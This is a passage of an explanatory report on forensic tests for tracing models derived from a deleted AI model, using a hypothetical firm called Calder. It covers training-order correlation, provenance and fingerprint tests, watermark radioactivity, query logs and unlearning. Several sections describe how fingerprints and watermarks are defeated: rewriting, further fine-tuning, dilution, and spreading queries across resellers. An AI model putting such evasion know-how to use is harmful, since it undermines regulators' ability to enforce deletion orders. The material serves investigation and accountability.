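ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of documents and d is the difference between a document's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A positive value is evidence of descent because it means the assistant tends to assign higher probability to the later documents.

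Suppose she tests five documents. The original trained on them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the assistant's probabilities rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, where 5 is the most probable. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Of the 120 ways to order five documents, eight give a ρ of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07.

This calculation is valid because Calder, like most developers, shuffled its data at random before training. If the assistant has no connection with that training run, its probabilities can't depend on the shuffle, so all 120 orders are equally likely. This holds even if the insurer trained on the same documents, because it would have shuffled them separately. The test therefore avoids the main objection that Zhang and colleagues raised to membership inference. The investigator doesn't have to guess how an unrelated model would behave,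 because the order was chosen at random, like the number in a canary.

The real correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so she needs many passages. For a large sample, she can convert the correlation ρ into a p-value by calculating t = ρ√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)) and looking it up in the t-distribution. If ρ is 0.01, a sample of 100,000 passages gives a t of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0008. A million passages give a t of 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²².

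She needs about a tenth as many queries if she subtracts the log-probabilities of an unrelated comparison model, much as in the test for a single email. In one experiment with 20 million tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a Pythia model against its own training order. The p-value was 0.21 without a comparison model, 0.008 with one of Meta's Llama models, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a sister model trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

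Calder's replacement would be such a sister model for the original if Calder really trained it from scratch. If it were secretly a descendant of the original, it would carry the same trace of the order, and subtracting it could hide the link between the assistant and the original.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with between 1 and 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Four of these six were versions of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, and fine-tuning had damaged three of them so badly that their loss on ordinary text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Every OLMo version had a p-value below 10⁻⁴. Six control models that had not trained in either of the Pythia orders all had p-values above 0.1.

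The test also revealed a mistake in the public documentation of one Pythia model, which states that the model trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The model's probabilities showed no link to the order of that version, but a very strong link (a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰) to the order of the version with duplicates.

Some services return only text, without probabilities. The investigator can then give the assistant the start of a training passage and check whether its next token matches the one in the passage. This estimates the probability only crudely, but with a single try on each of 3 million passages, it gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that querying a commercial service on 64 million tokens, which is usually enough, would have cost about $180 at May 2025 prices. A larger problem may be that the insurer would notice millions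 of odd queries or limit how many the investigator could send.

This test suits a deletion case especially well because the investigator does not need the forbidden data or the deleted weights. She could keep a million of the lawful documents and record when the original model was trained on each one, and nobody could use that list to rebuild the model or read the emails. Kuditipudi and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who don't want to reveal their data could, for example, publish only the order of the Wikipedia articles.

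Calder could defeat the test by handing over a list in a false order, so the custodian should try the list on the original model before anyone erases that model. If the order is genuine, the original model's probabilities will correlate with it.

Sometimes the only evidence is text that a suspect model has already written, such as a batch of letters from the insurer. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches to this harder problem, one of which searches the text for phrases from the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. That approach needed several hundred thousand tokens of text, even when nobody had modified the model.

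The other approach repeats the last part of the training run on reshuffled data and checks whether the text is more probable under the forbidden model than under the models from the repeated runs. It could work with a few hundred tokens, but in experiments with very small models it stopped working after the suspect was fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training used. It also requires a saved checkpoint of the forbidden model, not just a list of its training documents.

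### Comparing answers alone

Without weights or a training log, the investigator has to compare the text that the deleted model and the suspect write. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random unfinished sentences and count how often the models produce the same next token. They then repeat the count with control models known to be unrelated to the suspect.

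Suppose the assistant agrees with the original on 62% of 3,000 sentences, and the closest control agrees with it on 48%. If the assistant were equally close to both, the choice of sentences would almost never produce a gap that large. The test repeats this calculation for every control, corrects for the number of comparisons, and reports descent only if the assistant is significantly closer to the original than to every control.

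On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were truly parent and child, and the test found 80% to 90% of all true pairs. Using more prompts lowered the share of correct flags because the test began to pick up weaker similarities between unrelated models.

This happens because the p-value accounts only for chance in which sentences the tester chose. An independent model may still resemble the original more than the controls do, for example because the two learned from similar data. The choice of controls therefore matters. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls, the share of correct flags fell to 55% on the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on the more varied one. Calder's investigator should include other companies' email-writing models among the controls.

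*Stemma* compares models more selectively, using multiple-choice questions that the original gets wrong in an unusual way, much as a teacher who suspects copying looks for shared mistakes. A question qualifies only if the original picks the same wrong option when the options are reordered, clearly prefers it to the others, and an unrelated model rarely picks it. In a test on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, a related model matched the original's answers on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model matched on 21. On 40 selected questions, the related model matched on 39 and the unrelated one on 10.

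In a test on 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a second trial, which varied the settings used to run the suspect models, it detected 93.5%. The method needs only text from the suspect model, but choosing the questions requires the original model's probabilities, so someone has to choose them before the original is deleted. The list of questions and answers is short and contains nothing private, so it is one of the safest things to keep.

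The method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* also uses questions prepared in advance. A program searches for prompts that make the original model slightly prefer one randomly chosen word to another. An unrelated model is unlikely to share many of these slight preferences, but a descendant tends to keep them. The researchers tested 463 further-trained versions of five models and 230 compressed versions. They detected most of them with almost no false positives, and the ones they missed had usually lost much of their general ability.

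These tests check for one parent at a time, but a merged model has several. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* tests whether any candidate on a list is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest. If so, it moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test until no remaining candidate stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the final list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

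With enough prompts, the method is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of leaving out a true ancestor. There is no such limit on the chance of naming a model that isn't an ancestor, and Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make. An investigator can use the list to decide which models to examine next, but she shouldn't present the 5% as the chance that she has accused the wrong company.

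### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Every test that relies on similar answers can mistake shared training data for descent. The TokenPrint scores suggested this because models trained on identical data scored 0.48, while models with a shared base scored 0.39. To calculate each score, Wu and colleagues list the 20 next tokens that each model favours after a short prompt, then divide the number of tokens on both lists by the number of distinct tokens across the two. Two lists with 13 tokens in common score 13/27, or 0.48.

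A shared base can produce higher scores than shared data when the fine-tuning is light. Each of the two averages covers only three pairs, and the three fine-tuned models all came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had retrained them heavily on the answers of its R1 model. Their scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.57. For two Qwen models with lighter fine-tuning, the raw and assistant versions scored 0.76 and 0.81 against each other, while the highest score between Pythia models with identical data was 0.51. On this scale, shared data would be a plausible explanation for a score of 0.45 but a poor one for 0.8.

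Models trained on the same data can also resemble each other, even when they come from different companies or have different architectures. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with models trained on the same text collection, including some from another company and some with a different architecture. After correction for shared vocabulary, these pairs had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no known relationship. The similarity appeared within the first 1% of training, before the models could answer simple factual questions.

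Other researchers ran into the same problem with different measures. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test of Nikolić and colleagues to two Pythia models trained independently on two versions of the same text collection. The models agreed on 80% of next tokens, while one of them and its own fine-tuned version agreed on 77%, and the test falsely indicated descent with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's output probabilities were closer to those of the first Llama, which Meta trained separately, than to those of Code Llama, which Meta made by further training Llama 2.

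Comparing models' internal signals does not necessarily show whether one was built from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal signals of seven unrelated models on the same 200 questions. An earlier method treats a similarity below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, but every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so most of the excess over 0.5 came from training. One Qwen model was slightly more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own assistant version (0.674).

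A resemblance to the deleted model may well have an innocent explanation. Calder's replacement learned from the same lawful documents that made up 99% of the original's training set, so it will probably resemble the original on every one of these measures even if Calder trained it honestly from scratch. The investigator should use the replacement as a control when testing other suspect models. If the assistant is no closer to the original than the replacement is, its resemblance is very weak evidence that it was built from the original's weights.

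A high score can justify demanding the weights for an exact weight test or running the training-order test. These two tests are better suited to proving descent because their false-positive rates do not depend on the suspect model's training data.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

It can be hard to settle an accusation with a similarity score, as a public dispute showed in July 2025. An anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the case as one reason they built their program.

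The analysis used the attention weights, which determine how much each word in a text influences the others. The group calculated the standard deviation of these weights, a measure of how widely they vary, for every layer of a model and plotted the results as a curve. Further training changes the curve only slightly, so a model and its descendants should have similar curves. The correlation between the curves of Pangu and Qwen was 0.927. Unrelated pairs usually scored between about 0.3 and 0.7, and related ones above 0.9.

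Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen. The repository containing the analysis then went offline, so no neutral party could rerun it while the argument continued in the international press. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days about the score of 0.927 on its own until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs of models.

The score was a serious reason to investigate, since it lay far outside the usual range for unrelated models, but it wasn't proof. The usual range doesn't show how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927. To estimate that rate, the group would have needed many unrelated pairs, including models with similar designs and training methods. Each curve also has only a few dozen points, one per layer, and leaves out almost all the information in billions of weights. A test that compares individual hidden units uses far more of the evidence,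 and investigators can calculate or at least measure its false-positive rate.

Bin Adil and Aamir responded to the dispute by making their program more cautious. It prints the scores of unrelated pairs beside each result, describes a match as "statistically consistent with derivation", and gives no firm verdict if the estimated probability is between 50% and 90%. In a trial on 15 public models with well-documented parents, it identified all 13 true parents and falsely matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. With only 107 pairs, however, the actual false-positive rate could still be almost 3%.

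Unlike the anonymous group, an FTC investigator could demand the suspect's weights and ask a custodian to run the comparison in front of experts from both sides. She should still agree with the custodian on the test, the control models and the threshold before anyone sees a score, so nobody can accuse her of picking the measure that gave the highest score.

### Planted fingerprints

A developer can avoid most of these problems by planting a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. One method is to fine-tune the model to give a secret reply to a secret question. If the reply is a random ten-digit number, an unrelated model would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. A judge could follow that argument without knowing anything about neural networks.

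The developer has to plant the fingerprint before the copy leaves its control. The insurer received its copy of Calder's original before the order, so a fingerprint Calder planted afterwards would not be in that copy. A company under investigation also has little reason to mark a model it may later want to hide. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* notes that planting a fingerprint changes the model and can make it slightly worse.

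Calder might have planted a fingerprint to catch customers who broke their licences, so the FTC should ask for any secret questions and replies along with the watermark keys. If Calder had planted a different reply in each customer's copy, a match would also show whose copy had leaked.

### After fine-tuning, compression, pruning and merging

A surviving model has often changed since it split from the original. The table gives some test results for models that had changed in different ways.

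| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Still linked the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2 after 750 billion more tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's own training |
| Further training | Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | A p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶ for a Pythia model after it had doubled its training from 70,000 to 140,000 steps |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Favoured tokens (Wu and colleagues) | A score of 0.92 against the unrounded model |
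| Rounding to 4 bits | Favoured tokens (Wu and colleagues) | Scores of 0.82 and 0.85 for two models, barely above the highest score between two different models (0.81) |
| Pruning | Hidden units, second test (Zhu and colleagues) | Matched the layers of Llama 3.2 3B with the layers of the larger Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta had cut it down |

The second test by Zhu and colleagues also works on parts of a model. They replaced the hidden units of one layer at a time in a descendant of Llama 2 and trained the new units from scratch to imitate the old ones. The test still linked the retrained layer to Llama 2. They also found shared parts in two models with different designs, Mistral 7B and StripedHyena. An investigator can therefore look for a piece of the deleted model inside a larger one.

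Merged models need a different calculation. If a particular weight is 0.100 in Calder's original, 0.140 in the support version and 0.120 in the merge, the merge is halfway between its parents, so it is an equal mixture. Bin Adil and Aamir do this for about half a million sampled weights and find the proportions that fit best. They checked the method on public merges with published recipes. In one case, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions, although the merging method had randomly dropped some of the changes.

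Later fine-tuning makes a merge harder to recognise. The program measures the share of the unexplained difference that disappears when it adds a second parent. This share is close to 1 for an exact merge but only about 0.4 for a fine-tuned merge. For a model with a single parent, adding an irrelevant second one gives about 0.25, because models from the same family are so similar. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold at 0.30, which leaves only a small margin for telling a fine-tuned merge from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

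Tang and colleagues propose a newer test that needs the suspect model's weights but does not compare them directly. It records how strongly each layer changes the signal passing through the model, how that change varies from one layer to the next, and how far the signal has moved from its starting point. They report that this record still identifies related models after fine-tuning, pruning, rounding and merging. The record is under 0.3 megabytes, so a custodian could keep it without keeping a usable model.

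Companies make all of these changes for ordinary reasons, but some will also try to hide where a model came from. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a determined host could defeat ten planted or intrinsic fingerprinting schemes, most of them almost completely, while keeping the model useful to its customers. So if the investigator finds no match through queries alone, she should obtain the assistant's weights and compare them with the sealed copy before clearing the insurer.

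## Finding models trained on the deleted model's outputs

Distilled models are the hardest descendants to trace. Calder's student model learned from the original's answers but has none of its weights, so comparing weights would not link the two. Any resemblance between their answers could come from similar training data.

A model may have learned from the original's text for innocent reasons. People publish what language models write for them, and developers collect it along with the rest of the web. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions another route, in which a developer pays people to write training examples and some of them get theirs from ChatGPT. Calder's own data has this problem. The original drafted replies, and consenting users sent many of them, so the emails that Calder could lawfully use to train the replacement contain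 many sentences the original wrote. An investigator who finds traces of the original's text in a model still has to find out how much of that text was in the training data and how it got there.

### How a watermark passes from teacher to student

A watermark gives the best statistical evidence, if the deleted model's answers had one. One type slightly favours "green" tokens. For each new token, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose which part of the vocabulary is green. Someone with the key can work out which tokens were green at each position and count how many appear in a text.

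Sander and colleagues found that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark, an effect they call radioactivity. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 watermarked questions and answers, mixed these with unwatermarked ones in various proportions, and fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on each mixture.

To test a student model, the investigator counts green tokens in its text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position and she scores 10,000 tokens, a model that wasn't trained on the deleted model's outputs should produce about 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. A count of 2,650 would be about 3.5 standard deviations above that, with a p-value of about 0.0003.

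The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so learning which words are green after "thank you" doesn't teach a student model which are green after "best regards". Most of the student's text therefore contains no watermark signal. Sander and colleagues make detection more likely by scoring only the positions that follow combinations of tokens common in the teacher's text.

Repetition can also invalidate the test. A model that writes the same phrase 500 times may produce 500 green tokens, but they amount to one piece of evidence. A model may also copy green tokens from a watermarked prompt. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination once and ignore any that appeared in the prompt. Without these rules, models that had never seen watermarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in tests with only query access. With the rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a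 valid test should give.

The results depended on the tester's access to the student and on whether she had kept the answers the student trained on.

| What the tester can see of the student | Has she kept the answers it trained on? | Watermarked share of the fine-tuning data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Text only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Output probabilities | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
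| Text only | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

A sensitive watermark test makes the innocent explanation harder to exclude. If 5% of a model's fine-tuning data came from people who had used the deleted model to write their emails, the p-value could be one in 100,000 even though nobody had distilled the deleted model. A p-value that small is strong evidence that the watermark is present, but it doesn't show heavy copying.

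Watermarks that depend on more of the preceding tokens pass to student models less easily, because each combination of those tokens occurs less often in the training text. In one experiment, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ when it depended on two, and 0.04 when it depended on four.

### Ranking the real key among decoys

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) describes a test that does not need exact combinations of tokens to recur. The test uses the gradient of a text, which is a list of the small changes to a model's weights that would make the model more likely to write that text. It calculates gradients with a probe, a small public model that stays the same throughout and has no connection with the suspect model. The gradients of watermarked text point in a slightly different direction from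 those of unmarked text, and the direction depends on the watermark's key.

For Calder, with the numbers from their experiments, the test would work like this:

1. Before anyone erases the original, a custodian has it answer 512 questions using the real key. The custodian then repeats this with each of 999 decoy keys, which come from the same random generator but which Calder never used. Averaging the gradients of the answers for each key gives 1,000 reference gradients.
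2. The investigator puts 1,900 different questions to the suspect and averages the gradients of its answers.
3. All these gradients look alike, because all the texts do the same job in the same language. To remove what they share, she has 43 unrelated public models answer questions too, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and subtracts those directions from every gradient.
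4. She measures the cosine between what remains of the suspect's gradient and what remains of each reference gradient, then ranks the 1,000 keys by their scores.

The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of decoys and b is the number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key. If three decoys out of 999 beat the real key, p is 4/1,000, or 0.004. If none does, p is 0.001, the lowest value 999 decoys can give.

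This test uses the same logic as the one that renumbers a model's hidden units. If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, it is no more likely to match the real key than a decoy.

Chang and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-weight reasoning model into students of 24 designs, ranging from 135 million to 8.2 billion weights. They trained 50 students of each design for each of three watermark settings, or 1,200 students per setting. The students learned from the teacher's worked solutions to maths problems. The table compares the new test with Sander and colleagues' text-only test.

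| Preceding tokens the watermark depends on | New test, 0.1% false-positive rate | Older test, 0.1% | New test, 1% false-positive rate | Older test, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 29% | 86% | 52% |
| Two | 66% | 12% | 78% | 29% |
| Three | 45% | 1.3% | 65% | 7% |

Most of the student models that the new test missed had failed to learn much maths. The older test did better on two small Gemma models from Google, which had learned very little. With the one-token watermark, the older test caught 88% of the Gemma 2 students at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 7% for the new test.

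The false-positive rates in the table are averages over all the keys a developer might have drawn, but Calder used only one. Chang and colleagues checked each of their 1,000 keys against unrelated public models, using a threshold that should wrongly flag 5% of them. The typical key flagged 4.3%, but the worst flagged about a quarter of the models, nearly twice as many as chance alone would explain. An investigator should therefore try the real key on a wide range of unrelated models before relying on its rank, and report how often it ranked near the top.

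The test suits a deletion case because nearly all the work that needs the teacher can happen before the deletion. Generating the reference gradients took about 450 hours on a single processor, and they take up about 31 megabytes. A custodian could keep them and the probe after erasing the teacher, and nobody could rebuild the teacher from them. Testing each new suspect would take less than two hours of computing. A custodian who keeps only the watermark key could run the older test but could not generate new reference gradients once the teacher is gone.

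### How a student can lose the watermark

The new test works only on the subject that the student learned from the teacher. Chang and colleagues tried it on the same 100 maths students, using the one-token watermark and a 1% false-positive rate. It caught all of them on new problems from the collection they had trained on, but only 14% on a set of school maths problems and 1% on general chat. Calder's custodian should therefore prepare reference gradients for several subjects, starting with email replies, because a clean result on one subject is not evidence about the others.

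Diluting the training data also makes the watermark harder to detect. With the three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's training text was watermarked, and it caught more than 90% of students when 75% was watermarked. Chang and colleagues used unmarked text from the same teacher for the rest, but text from other sources would probably dilute the watermark in the same way. If so, the test would rarely flag a developer who accidentally trained on a little of the teacher's text, but it would also miss one who distilled the teacher and mixed in plenty of other material.

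Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their students again on about 1,900 unmarked solutions to coding and science problems. Before this step, the test for the one-token watermark detected every student at a 1% false-positive rate. Afterwards it detected 1%, no better than chance. Further training on maths in several languages left 16% detectable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, changed the weights very little and had almost no effect on detection with this watermark. Rounding the weights to 8 bits and pruning 10% of them also made little difference.

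The investigator can do better if she gets the student's weights. After the coding and science training, a weights-based version of the older test still caught 82% of the students at a 1% false-positive rate. But the researchers ran it on the exact texts the students had learned from. On other text from the same teacher, detection dropped by 41 to 87 percentage points. So she would need both the weights and a record of what the teacher wrote for the student.

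**Rewriting.** A distiller can also have another model rephrase the teacher's answers before training on them. Moderate rewriting cut detection to 33% or less, even at a generous 5% false-positive rate, without making the students worse at maths. Heavy rewriting also defeated the weights-based test when that test used the teacher's original answers.

A distiller would use these countermeasures only if they suspected a watermark. Calder's engineers made their student long before the order, to get a cheaper model, and probably had no reason to disguise anything. Both studies fine-tuned existing models, whereas Calder trained its student from scratch on the original's answers alone, so no other text would have diluted any watermark in those answers.

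A watermark doesn't necessarily mean that the suspect trained directly on the teacher's outputs. According to *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), a student can learn to write watermarked text, and an adversary could use such a student to fake the victim's watermark. Text with Calder's watermark might therefore have reached the suspect through a third model. A judge may also want to know who else had the watermark key.

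### Tests that need no watermark

If the original's answers had no watermark, the investigator can test how well the suspect predicts them. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) does this by combining evidence from many answers, much as dataset inference does with training records. Chen and Du used 500 questions and a Qwen model's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working it wrote on the way to each answer. They fine-tuned two groups of 50 small Llama models, one on the Qwen model's reasoning and the other on reference answers from elsewhere.

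For each question, they compared how well the two groups predicted the teacher's reasoning, which shows how much more likely a given score would be if a model had learned from the teacher than if it had not. The suspect's score on one question is weak evidence (AUC of at most 0.67), but the evidence accumulates across questions. If the average question favours distillation by a factor of only 1.02, then 500 independent questions favour it by 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. The pooled scores separated the two groups perfectly.

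Chen and Du compute a p-value by ranking the suspect among the independent models, using the same formula that Chang and colleagues use for keys. With 50 independent models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would require training 999 independent models. Adding a decoy key takes far less work, only about half an hour of extra text generation and calculation.

They also tested suspect models trained on paraphrased reasoning. With 20 models in each comparison group, the test still flagged every suspect at a threshold of 5%, but the suspects' scores fell between those of the two groups. Training a new comparison group on paraphrased text separated the scores cleanly again. An investigator would have to guess how the distiller had rewritten the answers, or train comparison groups for several kinds of rewriting.

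The larger weakness is that the innocent models had learned only from reference answers, while the guilty ones had learned from worked reasoning. An innocent developer's model may also have learned from worked reasoning, perhaps written by another company's model or by human tutors, and the experiment does not show how such a model would score. Calder's investigator should include comparison models trained on another AI's email replies. Otherwise she might flag every model that has learned to write like an AI assistant.

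The method also assumes that the suspect model trained on the same questions the investigator uses, and in the same way as the comparison models. The investigator can meet the first condition only if she knows what the distiller asked, which usually requires the teacher's query logs.

*Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of the teacher in how a student model divides work among its internal networks. Some language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. The researchers record which experts handle which subjects and which ones tend to work together. If they can't see inside a model, they train a mixture-of-experts model to imitate it on 280 prompts and record the imitator's pattern instead.

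For each of nine sets of training data, one study made a student model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and another trained without it. The test identified the distilled student in all nine pairs when it used models imitating the teacher and student, and in eight of nine when it looked inside the students directly. The study reports the second result as 94% because it averages accuracy over four subject areas, and the one mistake was in the area with the most pairs. Prompting the students to reveal which model they came from identified none of the distilled ones.

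Someone guessing at random would get at least eight of nine pairs right about 2% of the time, so the patterns probably contain some information about the teacher. But the test always picks one model from each pair, even if neither was trained on the teacher's outputs. An investigator usually has one suspect model and no matching model trained without those outputs. Without results from many unrelated models, she can't estimate the false-positive rate for a given score, so for now the method could help her decide which models to examine first.

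### Which developers now watermark their text

Until 2026, an investigator could rarely expect a commercial model's text to have a watermark. But since 2 August 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark the output of generative AI systems, including text, so that others can identify it as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026).

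| Developer | What it marks | Limits that matter for tracing students |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from its Claude models worldwide, including through its programming interface and cloud partners | For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control randomness |
| Google | Text from Gemini, using its SynthID system | |
| OpenAI | Text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, announced in October 2026 | Customers of its programming interface get the watermark only if they ask for it |

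Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID. When several next words would do equally well, the model normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, the key and the few words before determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, and no word becomes more likely overall. The watermark is sparse in code and factual passages, which leave little room for choice, so a student that learned mainly to write code might inherit much less of it.

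Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry the watermark, which now include several from before August. Anthropic limits access to its detector, but regulators can apply. The detector checks text, so testing a student model would also take the steps that Sander and colleagues or Chang and colleagues describe. The Meta researchers tried SynthID as the teacher's watermark. With three preceding tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, their test detected 96% of the students, while the older test detected 8%.

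The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI calls its watermarking system textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. By 6 November, TIMEWELL had not been able to confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

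By OpenAI's own figures, its watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). These figures are for single passages, whereas a test of a student model pools up to millions of tokens. Someone outside the EU who distills a model through the API would probably get unmarked text anyway, because the watermark is optional there.

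These systems were designed to show readers that an AI wrote something. A deletion case also requires identifying which model wrote it. Anthropic's key can show that Claude probably helped write a text, but the company doesn't claim that it can show which Claude model did. If a court ordered a company to delete one version of a model and the next version used the same key, an investigator could not tell whether a third model had been trained on outputs from the forbidden version or the lawful one. Calder should therefore give its replacement model a new key, and an order could require this.

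Someone with the model's weights can also usually leave out the watermark, because the software adds it while choosing words. The insurer ran its copy of the original on its own server, and Calder's engineers generated the student's 2 million training answers in-house, where they had no legal or practical reason to mark them. A watermark is therefore most useful for tracing customers and rivals who distilled the model through Calder's public service, and least useful against Calder itself.

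### What query logs can add

A provider's query logs record each question sent to the teacher model, the account that sent it, the time, and the response. For a deleted model, these logs may be the only record of who could have distilled it. Calder could look for accounts that sent huge numbers of questions, covered subjects no ordinary customer would need, or repeatedly requested detailed reasoning.

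Google and Anthropic both reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation in February 2026, according to Chen and Du. Chang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that distillers spread their queries over many accounts and over companies that resell access, so that no single stream of queries looks suspicious. An investigator using query logs might therefore trace the distiller only as far as a reseller, and would then need the reseller's records.

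Small-scale distillation is even harder to spot. In the Meta experiments, researchers sampled 5,000 answers from the teacher and kept 1,900. Fine-tuning a small model on those 1,900 raised its score on a standard maths test from about 49% to 69%. A busy business customer could send 5,000 questions in a day. An investigator who looks only for unusual volume will mostly find developers who, like Calder, trained a student from scratch.

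A watermark test becomes far stronger if the investigator can use Calder's logs to narrow the search from every customer to a few suspicious accounts. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on data that was 5% watermarked, and varied the fraction of the tester's collection of watermarked answers that the student had trained on. The typical p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on one in a thousand of those answers, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it had trained on one in ten.

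Without a watermark, logs are close to essential. Sander and colleagues found that membership inference could also give a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰, but only if the tester had the student model's training text and could see the model's output probabilities. They found no reliable test for a tester with neither a watermark nor the logs.

Keeping the logs creates a privacy problem. To draft a reply, Calder's original model needed the email that the user was answering as input, so every logged query contains private correspondence, some of it from users who never agreed to this. Calder could delete the questions and keep the answers, after screening the answers for quoted passages. For a text-only watermark test, the custodian could keep only the short token combinations from the answers, together with the key and some harmless prompts. Losing the original questions would weaken the test, because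 prompting a student model with its own training questions tends to bring out the watermark.

Calder's public service might have no record of the in-house student, since the engineers probably ran the original directly on Calder's servers. The investigator should ask for the log and output file of the job that generated the answers. If that file appears in the student's training log, she doesn't need a statistical test to show that the student was trained on the original's answers.

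If the suspect model belongs to an outside developer, the verifier can demand its training data and the deleted model's logs, then search the training data for passages from the logs. The number and arrangement of the matches would help her distinguish distillation from accident. A developer could pick up a few hundred of the deleted model's sentences without trying, scattered among web pages and forwarded emails. But if the training data contains 300,000 of the deleted model's answers, each paired with its original question, and the questions all came from one group of accounts, someone collected them on purpose.

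## Checking a retrained or unlearned replacement

Calder wants to keep selling its reply-drafting product. It could try either to train a new model without the 500,000 forbidden emails, as it says it did in April, or to keep the original and use unlearning to remove the emails' influence. Retraining took Calder a month, while unlearning may need only a hundred or so small updates to the weights.

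Everalbum's wording leaves little room for unlearning. Calder used the emails to develop the original model, so it remains a model developed "in whole or in part" with them, however much Calder alters it. To allow unlearning, the FTC would have to write the order differently. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose matching the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning in some cases and deletion of the whole model in more serious ones. They regard unlearning as only a partial remedy. An agency that accepted it would also need a way to tell whether it had worked.

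### Guarantees from construction and claims from measurement

Achille and colleagues classify methods as structural or empirical, and also by when the developer has to act. In structural methods, the way a developer builds the model keeps the data's influence out or makes it easy to remove. Empirical methods may require someone to measure how much influence remains.

| Method | When the developer must act | What supports the claim |
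|---|---|---|
| Retraining | After the problem appears | The new model never trained on the data |
| Unlearning | After the problem appears | Measurements of the altered model |
| Compartmentalisation | During the original training | The developer removed every part that trained on the data |
| Dataset emulation (the "clean room") | Before training the final model | The final model trained only on synthetic data |
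| Differential privacy | During the original training | A proof that limits the influence of any small part of the data |

In compartmentalisation, the developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a record, the developer deletes or retrains only the sub-model that learned from it. If Calder had put every email from users who had not consented into one shard, it could have dropped that sub-model and kept the rest. But it scattered the emails through the training set, so nearly every shard would have contained some. Smaller shards also make weaker sub-models. In one comparison of image classifiers, removing a record with compartmentalisation took as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for retraining, but the classifiers made more mistakes.

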